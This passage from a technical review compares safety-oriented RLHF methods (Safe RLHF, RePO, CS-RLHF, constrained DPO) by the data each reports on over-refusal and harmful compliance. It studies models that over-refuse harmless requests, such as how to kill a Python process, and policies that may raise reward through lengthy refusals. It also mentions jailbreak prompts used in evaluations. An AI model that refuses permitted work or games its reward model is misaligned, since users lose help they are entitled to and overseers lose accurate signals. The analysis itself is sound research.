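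A model can become less harmful by refusing more requests indiscriminately, so the large fall in harmful responses doesn't show whether the model still answers harmless ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how well models retain safety training, makes this point and therefore measures refusals on both the safe and the unsafe prompts of XSTest. *OR-Bench* (2024) found that models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones. A model whose harmful responses fell from 53% to 2% could plausibly over-refuse too, and Dai and colleagues' evaluation could not have detected it.

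### Was the adaptive multiplier better than a fixed weight?

Dai and colleagues' main evidence that Safe RLHF does not make models overly cautious is a comparison with reward shaping, which keeps the weight on cost fixed. They tried seven weights and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model with Alpaca-7B.

| Fixed weight on cost | Reward's share of the total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | 99%, 67% | Gained helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
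| 1, 2 | 50%, 33% | Smaller improvements than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10, 100 | 17%, 9%, 1% | Gained harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

Policies trained with a high fixed weight on cost became less helpful, so the danger is real. Safe RLHF avoided that outcome and did better than every fixed weight in the comparison, which is good evidence that its multiplier didn't stay too high throughout training.

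The reason adapting the weight helped is less clear. For a given KL penalty, the best policy depends on the multiplier's current value, not its history, so if $\lambda$ had settled at 0.2, reward shaping with a fixed weight of 0.2 would have had the same best policy. The adaptive method may have done better because its multiplier ended between two tested weights, such as 0.01 and 0.5, which are far apart. The order of training could also matter, because a policy that first learns to avoid harm under a high multiplier and then learns to be helpful under a low one may differ from any policy that a fixed weight would produce in the same number of updates. The two methods may also have differed in the strength of the KL penalty relative to reward, which in Safe RLHF changes with $\lambda$.

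Whichever explanation is right, the adaptive multiplier spares developers from having to guess the weight or train seven models to find it. But the comparison measured win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model could beat all seven alternatives on both and still refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Two scores of this kind can also miss over-refusal because a model can be both too cautious and too harmful. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety data, the model refused to write a piece of code but still produced harmful content elsewhere.

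### An outside test of Beaver

In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Beaver-7B and seven other chat models on the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 300 questions from their own set, OKTest. To build OKTest, they collected more than a thousand sensitive words, asked GPT-4 to write safe questions containing them, and checked the questions by hand.

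Each model answered with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. For Beaver, this was the original Llama 2 prompt, which tells the model to be helpful "while being safe" and to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. GPT-4 then classified each response as compliance or refusal, with instructions that followed XSTest's definitions and counted partial refusals as refusals. Three people also judged three other models' responses on OKTest, and their judgements were close to GPT-4's.

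| Model | XSTest, no system prompt | XSTest, safety prompt | OKTest, no system prompt | OKTest, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 18.8% | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 44.8% | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 38.0% | 54.4% | 22.3% | 45.7% |

Without a system prompt, Beaver refused about 17 of the 250 XSTest prompts. Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, refused 10. On OKTest, however, Vicuna refused more often than Beaver. These results do not suggest that Beaver was unusually cautious for a small chat model of its time.

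Beaver contrasts more sharply with Llama 2, which refused more than five times as many XSTest prompts when neither model had a system prompt. Meta also trained Llama 2 with separate scores for safety and helpfulness, but Dai and colleagues note that developers had to adjust their weights by hand. The gap shows that much worse over-refusal can arise without an adaptive multiplier, but it doesn't show that the multiplier prevents over-refusal, because the two models also differ in their training data, starting point and amount of safety training.

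The safety prompt nearly tripled Beaver's refusal rate on XSTest and more than quadrupled Vicuna's, so becoming overcautious when told to be safe is not unique to Safe RLHF. Small differences in these figures also deserve little weight. When Shi and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to put usefulness above safety, Beaver still refused 15.8% of XSTest prompts, more than twice its rate with no system prompt, but only 5.0% of OKTest questions.

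Shi and colleagues also looked for the cause of false refusals in two of the models, Llama 2 chat and Vicuna. They asked each model to classify a sentence as safe or unsafe and estimated how much a word such as "kill" influenced the prediction. The influence was similar whether the sentence was about killing a person or killing a Python process. Vicuna's developers didn't train it against a Safe RLHF cost model, so sensitivity to alarming words can arise without one. Shi and colleagues suggest that learned reward models may contain similar shortcuts, but they didn't test this.

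Their remedy changes how a model chooses its next word and needs no training. If $y$ stands for the model's scores for possible next words with the safety prompt, and $y'$ for its scores without the prompt, the method uses

$$y-2.5\,(y-y')$$

This removes the safety prompt's effect on the scores and then shifts them further in the opposite direction. Beaver's refusal rate fell to 2.2% on XSTest and 2.0% on OKTest. The model could evidently still give substantive answers to most of the prompts it had refused, which is evidence against the worry that training had almost eliminated those answers.

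### How much did Safe RLHF add?

Without the starting model's refusal rate, a reader could wrongly attribute all of a trained model's refusals to the training. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) studies a different training method, which teaches a model to reject undesirable descriptions of itself. The trained model's refusal rate on 1,000 difficult OR-Bench prompts was 13 percentage points higher than the starting model's, which was already 53%.

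Shi and colleagues didn't test Alpaca-7B, so the change in refusal rate from Alpaca to Beaver is unknown. Even if Alpaca had refused nothing, Safe RLHF could have raised the rate by at most 6.8 points on XSTest and 6.7 on OKTest without a system prompt, or by 18.4 and 13.6 points with the safety prompt. The true increases are probably smaller, since instruction-tuned models without much safety training also refuse some of these prompts.

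Shi and colleagues also call the model Beaver-7B without giving the round. The low refusal rate is stronger evidence in Dai and colleagues' favour if the model was Beaver-v3 than if it was Beaver-v1, the round least likely to overshoot.

Beaver's refusal rates also cover only harmless prompts, so they don't show whether it could tell harmless requests from dangerous ones or was just willing to answer most requests.

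### The human verdict in the CS-RLHF study

In the audit by Pandit and colleagues, human reviewers credited the Safe RLHF policy with a "correct non-refusal" on 221 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Taken literally, this gives a refusal rate of 11.6% (29 prompts), which lies between Shi and colleagues' figures with and without a safety prompt.

On that reading, the policy answers nearly all harmless requests even though it was trained with a cost model that rejects nearly everything. But if "correct" only means that reviewers judged the response safe, as the results for unsafe prompts suggest, a policy that refused every harmless request would have scored close to 250. The cost model's apparent strictness may also come from a misplaced cut-off. The comparison is consistent with a policy much less cautious than its cost model, but it can't establish that on its own.

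Pandit and colleagues' judgements of helpfulness are easier to interpret. In a version of their audit with 1,000 random prompts, experts reviewed the Safe RLHF policy's responses that the CS-RLHF cost model had passed. They confirmed 714 as safe and found only 47 of those (6.6%) unhelpful.

A smaller test sampled ten responses from the policy for each of 80 prompts and kept the one with the best combined score for reward and cost. An expert judged 76 of these helpful, 49 safe and 44 both. (These counts imply 81 responses, so at least one must be slightly off.) Selecting the best of ten probably made the policy look more helpful than it usually is. Even so, the policy's main fault on these prompts was giving harmful help, since about 30 responses were helpful but unsafe and only around five were safe but unhelpful.

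This doesn't rule out over-refusal, because Pandit and colleagues drew the prompts from their own dataset, which includes many attempts to provoke harm. But it does make it hard to call the Safe RLHF policy generally overcautious.

### Why might the policy be less cautious than its cost model?

Part of the explanation may be that errors which depend only on the prompt cancel out when the policy chooses between answering and refusing. Three features of the original training could also have limited over-refusal.

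The KL penalty pulls the policy toward Alpaca-7B, but only weakly at Dai and colleagues' setting. Suppose the reference model answers a harmless request 99% of the time and $\lambda=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, refusing becomes as likely as answering in the best policy once its value of $R-\lambda C$ is higher by

$$0.1\times\ln 99\approx0.46$$

That gap is small compared with the change of almost 19 points in average response cost between Alpaca-7B and the first-round Beaver. If the penalty had been the only protection, a policy trained for long enough would have crossed many gaps of that size. Limited training may have helped more, since PPO moves the policy in small steps and can stop well before it reaches the highest-scoring policy.

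The second possible protection is the supervised loss on Alpaca's 52,000 instruction examples. It should keep a model answering ordinary requests, but it may not stop the model from refusing harmless requests that contain alarming words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested safety fine-tuning on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, using Alpaca data as the harmless part of the training set. After fine-tuning, the models refused benign prompts much more often. Replacing the Alpaca data with harmless examples designed around the cues that trigger refusals brought the refusal rate below its starting level, even with far fewer examples.

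That experiment used supervised training, with no reward model to reward helpful answers, so its results may not apply to Safe RLHF. It still casts doubt on the idea that Alpaca data alone kept Beaver from over-refusing. Most ordinary instructions contain nothing alarming, so a model can keep answering them well while learning to refuse anything that mentions a weapon.

The starting model is probably the most important of the three. Alpaca-7B had so little safety training that Beaver learned most of its refusal habits during Safe RLHF. If a starting model already refuses many harmless requests, a smaller multiplier is enough to make it over-refuse. In the earlier bleach example with $\beta=1$, refusing becomes more likely than answering at a multiplier of about 1.9 if the reference model answers 99% of the time, but at about 0.87 if it answers 62% of the time, the rate at which Llama 2 chat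 answered the XSTest prompts without a system prompt. Results for Beaver could therefore underestimate the risk of over-refusal for developers who apply Safe RLHF to a model with extensive safety training.

A low refusal rate can also overstate how useful a weak model is. If Beaver misunderstood a question and gave an irrelevant answer, that would still count as compliance, even though it didn't help the user.

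### Over-refusal without a Lagrange multiplier

Even if a test showed that Beaver refused more harmless prompts than Alpaca-7B, the Lagrange multiplier might not be the cause, because other kinds of safety training have the same side effect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusals and harmful compliance across many models, describes over-refusal as a known consequence of stronger safety optimization in general.

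In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), researchers at OpenAI found that PPO with human safety data made the model much safer but increased over-refusals by almost 14% in the human evaluation. They then added rewards based on written rules for how the model should respond to different kinds of request. Applying these rules to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusals by 16% compared with using that data alone. The reward signal was probably the cause in this case, since changing it removed much of the problem.

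Supervised safety training without a cost constraint can also produce refusal rates on harmless requests similar to Beaver's. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a model trained this way to give fixed refusals to harmful requests refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. The 9.2% rate is a little above Beaver's 6.8%, though the models and judges differ. To attribute over-refusal to the multiplier, researchers would need models that differ only in how training sets the weight on cost. Dai and colleagues trained such models for the fixed-weight comparison but compared them on helpfulness and harmlessness, not on refusals of harmless requests.

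### From research models to deployed assistants

The Safe RLHF policies in these tests are research models. Beaver has 7 billion parameters and is derived from the first LLaMA model, which Meta released in early 2023. Dai and colleagues trained it only for single-turn conversations. Its refusal rate can't be used to predict that of a deployed assistant, which usually has a larger underlying model, a system prompt and several kinds of safety training.

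Those differences could raise or lower over-refusal. *OR-Bench* found that newer models usually over-refused less than their predecessors, and that the GPT-4 family was much safer than an earlier GPT-3.5 model while rejecting few harmless prompts. A more capable policy may better distinguish requests that only sound dangerous from those that are, but that helps little if the cost model still assigns much lower costs to refusals than to good answers.

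## Does a penalty that stops at the safety limit reduce over-refusal?

Safe RLHF's penalty rewards lower cost even when every likely response is already harmless. A rectified penalty counts only cost above the limit. In Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), Peng and colleagues apply this cut-off to each response, which removes the reward for extra caution. Pandit and colleagues' CS-RLHF instead applies it to the average over a batch, which does not remove that reward.

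### How RePO trains a model

RePO returns to the goal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, a cost of zero or less for every response. A policy meets this goal exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\{C(x,y)\}^+\big]=0,\qquad \{C\}^+=\max(C,0)$$

The positive part $\{C\}^+$ is never negative, so harmless responses can't offset harmful ones. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
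2. RePO splits the batch into safe responses, with $C\le0$, and unsafe ones, with $C>0$.
3. Safe responses contribute only the PPO objective for reward.
4. Unsafe responses contribute $(\mathcal{L}_R-\lambda\mathcal{L}_C)/(1+\lambda)$, where $\mathcal{L}_R$ and $\mathcal{L}_C$ are the objectives for reward and cost.
5. The policy takes one step on the sum of all contributions, divided by the batch size.
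6. The penalty weight rises by $\alpha$ times the batch average of $\{C\}^+$, up to a cap: $\lambda\leftarrow\min(\lambda+\alpha\,\overline{\{C\}^+},\,\lambda_{\max})$.

The average of $\{C\}^+$ can't be negative, so the amount added in the last step can't be either, and $\lambda$ never falls. A Lagrange multiplier would fall when the policy is below the limit, so Peng and colleagues call $\lambda$ a penalty instead.

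In the Alpaca-7B experiments, $\lambda$ started at 1 and was capped at 15, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. The untrained model's average cost on the test prompts was 6.24, and the average of the positive part of its cost must be at least as high. If the training prompts were similar and the policy didn't improve, $\lambda$ would reach the cap within about 23 updates.

RePO's theorem shows that the penalised problem is equivalent to the strict one if $\lambda$ can grow without limit. The result is mostly formal, because the probability of harmful text never quite reaches zero, and neither does the average of $\{C\}^+$. RePO caps $\lambda$ at 15, so it penalises harmful responses heavily but doesn't forbid them.

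The batch procedure also differs slightly from the formula. $\mathcal{L}_C$ compares a response's raw cost with the cost predicted for that prompt. If a prompt usually produces a cost of 8, an unsafe response with a cost of 3 is better than expected, so the cost term makes it more likely. But safe responses gain nothing directly from a lower cost, which matters most for over-refusal.

### Why a λ that never falls need not cause caution

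The table compares the best policy under Safe RLHF with the best policy under RePO's penalty at several values of $\lambda$. It uses the earlier example, in which a harmless request about storing bleach and a harmful request are equally common, the cost limit is 0 and $\beta=1$.

| Method | λ | Refuses the harmless request | Complies with the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0.62 | 38% | 62% |
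| RePO | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| RePO | 1.5 | 5% | 2% |
| RePO | 15 | 5% | almost 0% |

Answering the bleach question has a cost of −2 and refusing has a cost of −6, so RePO penalises neither. Raising $\lambda$ affects only the harmful request. RePO also keeps the full weight on reward for safe responses, whereas Safe RLHF divides that weight by $1+\lambda$ for every response.

This protection depends on the cost model giving good answers a cost of zero or less. Suppose it mistakenly gives the bleach answer a cost of +1. A model trained with RePO would then refuse 12% of the time at $\lambda=1$, half the time at $\lambda=3$ and almost always at $\lambda=15$. With Safe RLHF, the model would already refuse half the time at $\lambda=0.43$, but the multiplier could fall again later, whereas RePO's penalty for the mistaken cost would not shrink for the rest of training because its multiplier can't fall.

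Peng and colleagues gave cost even more weight by scaling the reward objective by 0.1 for Alpaca-7B and 0.05 for Llama3.2-3B, while leaving the cost objective at full size. They say that careful scaling keeps the model from writing meaningless text that scores well on the reward and cost models. With this scaling, an unsafe score can also outweigh a large gain in helpfulness even when $\lambda$ is low.

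### How RePO compared with Safe RLHF and SACPO

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO (Wachi et al., 2024), which trains on preference pairs for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. They used the cost model to judge responses to test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge responses to a different mix of prompts. The table shows reward relative to the starting model.

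| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o | Wins / losses against start, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | n/a | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | n/a |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | 50.78% / 8.72% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | 63.17% / 18.22% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | 67.64% / 7.95% |
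| Llama3.2-3B | None | n/a | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | n/a |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | 43.99% / 23.06% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | 40.70% / 30.81% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | 65.31% / 9.50% |

RePO was the safest method for both starting models and the only one that raised reward while bringing average cost below zero. SACPO gained more reward on Llama3.2-3B but left the average cost well above the limit.

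Peng and colleagues' comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF varied other settings besides rectification, although they treat it as a test of rectification alone. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was Beaver-v1, from Dai and colleagues' first round of training. It was trained with the same cost limit as RePO but with a KL penalty of 0.1 rather than RePO's 0.05.

For Llama3.2-3B, the RePO paper trained both the RePO and Safe RLHF models, with a limit of 0 and a KL penalty of 0.05. But RePO's policy had a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's, and the paper lists a reduced reward scale only for RePO. Safe RLHF's multiplier also had a floor of 1, which removed the method's main protection against excess caution.

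### What a cost far below zero implies

RePO's penalty doesn't reward costs below zero, yet its average cost was even lower than Safe RLHF's for both starting models. A low average cost alone is therefore weak evidence that training kept rewarding caution.

The average cost of harmless responses alone is more informative. Nobody reports it, but we can calculate it from the safety rates in the table if we assume an average cost for the remaining harmful responses.

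| Starting model | Method | Harmless average if harmful responses average 5 | Harmless average if harmful responses average 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −14.3 | −14.9 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −14.6 | −14.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −10.5 | −12.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −14.1 | −14.6 |

Safe RLHF's harmless responses had about the same cost scores as RePO's for Alpaca-7B and higher scores for Llama3.2-3B. They should have scored lower than RePO's if Safe RLHF's reward for extra caution had been the main cause of its low costs. This supports the earlier explanation that replacing harmful replies with ordinary harmless ones is enough to lower the average cost. Many of those harmless replies could still be refusals, so the result doesn't rule out over-refusal in either model.

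RePO's higher reward doesn't show that it over-refuses less, either. In one of the paper's sample outputs, a user asks for a baseball player's home address, a request that annotators for the Safe RLHF data would expect a model to refuse. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B refuses in one sentence. The RePO version also refuses, but takes about 160 words and includes advice on following the player on social media and protecting one's own data. If the reward model prefers refusals like this, RePO could gain reward without answering any more requests. A single example can't show how much of the gain came from this.

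### Why the two safety rates disagree

The cost model rated 90.58% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated only 51.16% safe. Alpaca-7B had a gap too (43.99% versus 23.74%) without any Safe RLHF training, so the Safe RLHF model's gap may not be entirely due to overoptimization.

Most of GPT-4o's prompts came from four other sets, which cover physical safety, hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. Some of these prompts are hard in a different way, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque. Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model on these sets because they doubted it would score them accurately.

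GPT-4o also judged 100 prompts from the Safe RLHF test set, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

| Starting model | Method | Safe, cost model, full test set | Safe, GPT-4o, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44% | 48% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 91% | 81% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 81% | 69% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96% | 94% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 42% | 37% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 77% | 73% |
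| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 54% | 35% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91% | 86% |

Most of the gap disappears. The remaining 10 points for Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B could reflect some overoptimization, but a rate of 81% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points. SACPO has larger gaps, although it trains on preference pairs rather than directly against the cost model's scores. RePO's gaps are small, so its better safety scores probably don't come only from using the same cost model for training and testing.

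### CS-RLHF applies the cut-off to the average

Switching the safety pressure on and off according to the average cost is an older idea. *CRPO*, a 2020 method for general reinforcement learning, estimates whether the policy meets each constraint within a tolerance. If the policy meets them all, the method takes a step to improve reward alone, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce a violation.

CS-RLHF always keeps reward in the objective and adds a penalty of fixed strength when average cost exceeds the limit $L$:

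$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\big(J_C(\theta),0\big),\qquad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]-L$$

Here $c$ is the CS-RLHF cost model's score, which ranges from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Training also includes a KL penalty. There is no multiplier to update, so none can overshoot.

When the average cost is above the limit, though, the penalty applies to every response in the batch, including safe ones. Suppose four responses have costs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 and the limit is 0.4. Their average is 0.54, so the penalty applies. With $\lambda=20$, the value Pandit and colleagues used, lowering the third response's cost from 0.3 to 0.05 raises the objective by $20\times0.25/4=1.25$. Lowering a harmful response's cost from 0.9 to 0.65 raises it by the same amount. A RePO-style penalty with a cut-off of 0.4 for each response would not reward the first change.

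If the average is below 0.4, CS-RLHF penalises nothing, so safety compensation can still occur.

In fact, for the same rewards, costs and limit, the exact solution of CS-RLHF's objective is the same as Safe RLHF's. Let $\pi^*$ be Safe RLHF's best policy and $\lambda^*$ its exact multiplier, and count the KL penalty as part of $J_R$. By the definition of that solution, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

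$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda^*J_C(\pi)\le J_R(\pi^*)$$

If $\lambda\ge\lambda^*$, then $\lambda\max(J_C(\pi),0)\ge\lambda^*J_C(\pi)$, so

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(J_C(\pi),0\big)\le J_R(\pi^*)$$

The policy $\pi^*$ reaches this bound because it meets the limit and incurs no penalty. In the two-request example, the best policy under CS-RLHF's objective with any $\lambda$ above 0.62 therefore still refuses the bleach question 38% of the time and complies with the harmful request 62% of the time. Averaged rectification could make training steadier, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

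Small batches make the method somewhat more like RePO. Pandit and colleagues used four prompts per device and checked the average in each minibatch. If a tenth of responses are harmful with a cost of 0.95 and the rest have a cost of 0.05, about 5% of these minibatches have an average above 0.4, so the penalty would still act occasionally even though the overall average is only 0.14. With one response per batch, the rule would apply to each response separately.

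### Did the penalty ever switch off?

The published settings make it hard to tell. Pandit and colleagues list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but their formula subtracts the threshold from a cost that is never negative. If the formula is taken literally, the average cost always exceeds the limit and the penalty never stops. CS-RLHF would then be ordinary reward shaping with a fixed weight of 20.

They may instead have followed Dai and colleagues' sign convention, in which a setting of −0.4 means a limit of +0.4. That limit would be quite loose, since a policy with the costs of 0.95 and 0.05 used above could meet it while giving harmful responses 39% of the time. The trained policy was much safer than that on test prompts. Reviewers judged 93.6% of its responses safe on the team's own set.

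CS-RLHF's bounded cost scale may limit over-refusal more than its cut-off does. In the bleach example, $\sigma$ turns the raw costs of −2 and −6 into 0.119 and 0.002. While the penalty is on, refusing lowers it by only about 2.3 points at $\lambda=20$, less than the 3 points of reward that refusing loses. At $\lambda=30$, refusing lowers the penalty by 3.5 points and becomes the more likely response.

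Pandit and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried $\lambda=30$. All the responses in their plot scored as safe, but many had low rewards, and they concluded that the penalty suppressed responses that were safe and potentially useful. A version that varied $\lambda$ between 3 and 10 left many jailbreak responses unsafe. Developers therefore still have to choose how much caution to accept when fixing the penalty.

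### What the theorem guarantees

The CS-RLHF theorem assumes that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. It states that the best policy under the penalty earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit and, if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, has an average cost at most $\epsilon$ above the limit.

The reward claim is correct, but the constant is too small by a factor of two. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward, which doesn't follow from the stated bounds. Without that assumption, let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the penalty and $v$ the amount by which it exceeds the limit. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$,

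$$\lambda v\le J_R(\hat\pi)-J_R(\pi^*)\le 2R_{\max}$$

so the theorem needs $\lambda\ge2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

A two-response example confirms this. Let $R_{\max}=1$ and $\lambda=20$, so that the published theorem allows an excess of at most 0.05. The first response has a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the limit, so it incurs no penalty and scores −1. The second has a reward of +1 and a cost 0.09 above the limit, so it scores $1-20\times0.09=-0.8$. The best policy therefore always gives the second response and exceeds the limit by 0.09.

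The corrected guarantee is weak at the settings used in training. If rewards range over 10 points, $\lambda=20$ guarantees only that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing that bound to 0.05 would require $\lambda=200$. The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum of an average, so it guarantees nothing about individual responses or refusals.

### How people judged CS-RLHF

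Human judges compared responses from CS-RLHF with those of three other models on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. The win rates below count a tie as half a win. P-SACPO is a variant of SACPO.

| Opponent | CS-RLHF win rate, helpfulness | CS-RLHF win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
| P-SACPO | 57% | 51% |

CS-RLHF did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but its gain in helpfulness was smaller than the "approximately 60%" in the paper's abstract. Its harmlessness advantage over SACPO, 554 wins to 509, is small enough to be due to chance.

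These comparisons combine the effects of the new penalty and the new cost model. Pandit and colleagues separated the two effects by training with each combination of penalty and cost model, on their own prompts and on JailbreakBench. Each cell below gives the result with Safe RLHF's Lagrangian method, then with the CS-RLHF penalty.

| Prompts | Cost model | Safe | Safe but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
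| Team's own set | Safe RLHF | 64.0% → 70.3% | 4.8% → 7.3% |
| Team's own set | CS-RLHF | 75.3% → 93.6% | 9.7% → 3.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Safe RLHF | 57.0% → 67.5% | 10.0% → 5.0% |
| JailbreakBench | CS-RLHF | 71.0% → 91.5% | 6.5% → 6.0% |

The new penalty made the policy safer in all four cases. JailbreakBench responses scored by WildGuard, an external safety classifier, showed similar gains. Safe but unhelpful responses fell clearly in two cases, barely changed in one and rose in the other.

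The cut-off may not be responsible for the gains, because the new method also fixed $\lambda$ at 20 and stopped dividing by $1+\lambda$. A run with the same fixed weight and no cut-off would have separated the cut-off's effect from that of the other two changes.

### Did either method reduce refusals of harmless requests?

RePO's design should reduce the pressure to refuse, but Peng and colleagues' results don't establish that the trained model refuses less. They didn't measure over-refusal in the February 2025 revision of their paper, and they told GPT-4o to prioritise harmlessness when it compared two responses, so a model could win by refusing.

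The relevant CS-RLHF results show little change. On XSTest's safe prompts, human reviewers credited it with only four more correct responses than Safe RLHF (225 against 221). Even if "correct" means more than "safe", that difference could easily be chance. In the audit of 1,000 prompts, experts found 6.3% of CS-RLHF's confirmed safe responses unhelpful (53 of 842), about the same as Safe RLHF's 6.6%.

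The strict safety labels that Pandit and colleagues used could also encourage refusals. Any useful answer to a question about locks or poisons may contain information that someone could misuse, and a rectified penalty still penalizes an answer that the cost model scores above the limit.

Two newer methods address over-refusal directly by treating harmless prompts separately. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores each response for safety, utility and honesty. The reward prioritises safety on harmful prompts and combines all three scores on benign ones, so that a very safe but useless response to a benign prompt does not earn a high reward. The method also applies its KL penalty only on benign prompts, to limit how far training changes the model's behaviour there.

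*Every Sample Counts* (2026) constrains over-refusal directly by requiring a high probability of refusal on each unsafe training prompt and a low one on each safe training prompt. It uses supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, and it identifies refusals by opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so it would miss a polite evasion. The constraints also didn't generalise well in early experiments with a 30,000-example Safe RLHF dataset, so later experiments used the larger BeaverTails dataset. Even with a separate limit for every training prompt, the model therefore still needs to be tested on harmless requests it hasn't seen.

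## Does setting the multiplier without online reinforcement learning help?

Safe RLHF adjusts $\lambda$ while PPO is changing the policy, so the multiplier can lag and overshoot. Several later methods avoid this by training on stored preference data or by leaving the model's weights unchanged. These methods can make $\lambda$ steadier, and the reported helpfulness and harm scores are better for some of them, but neither result shows that a model refuses fewer harmless requests. Most of these methods are also designed to reach the same kind of optimal policy as Safe RLHF, including its tendency to refuse.

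### Training on stored preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With no cost term, solving that formula for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO can therefore put the policy itself in the reward model's place. The policy's own probabilities give each response an implied reward,

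$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

and DPO trains the policy to predict which response annotators preferred, with the same loss that a reward model uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The policy doesn't write any responses during this training, which makes DPO cheaper than PPO and usually more stable.

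The same argument works for a fixed multiplier if $R-\lambda C$ replaces $R$. But annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so nobody collected preferences for the combined score. A developer also still needs a value for $\lambda$.

### Searching for the multiplier

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* creates the missing preferences with pretrained reward and cost models. Its method, constrained DPO, gives response $y_1$ the following chance of beating $y_2$:

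$$P_\lambda(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big([R-\lambda C](x,y_1)-[R-\lambda C](x,y_2)\big)$$

It relabels the data this way, trains a policy on the new labels with DPO, and samples from that policy to estimate its average cost $\bar C$. It then updates the multiplier and repeats:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha(\bar C-L)$$

where $L$ is the cost limit. With $\alpha=0.04$ and a limit of 0, an average cost of −2.5 would lower $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.4. Each update responds to a policy trained for the current multiplier, so there is less lag than in Safe RLHF. The method also keeps the policy from every round and returns the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit, so a bad final round does no damage.

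The experiment started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on BeaverTails and used 15,000 BeaverTails preference pairs. After each round, the method estimated the cost from four responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The multiplier settled near 0.4. The table gives scores on 2,000 test prompts, computed with the same reward and cost models that the method used in training.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of costs (±) |
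|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

The version with $\lambda=0.4$ is the best by the method's own standard, because it has the highest reward of the models that meet the limit, but it probably isn't very safe. If the spread is a standard deviation and costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of its responses have costs above zero, compared with 22% at $\lambda=1$ and 13% for Beaver-v1. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, it explained how to scout a route and hide the goods from customs. A more accurate search for $\lambda$ found a policy that met the limit through safety compensation.

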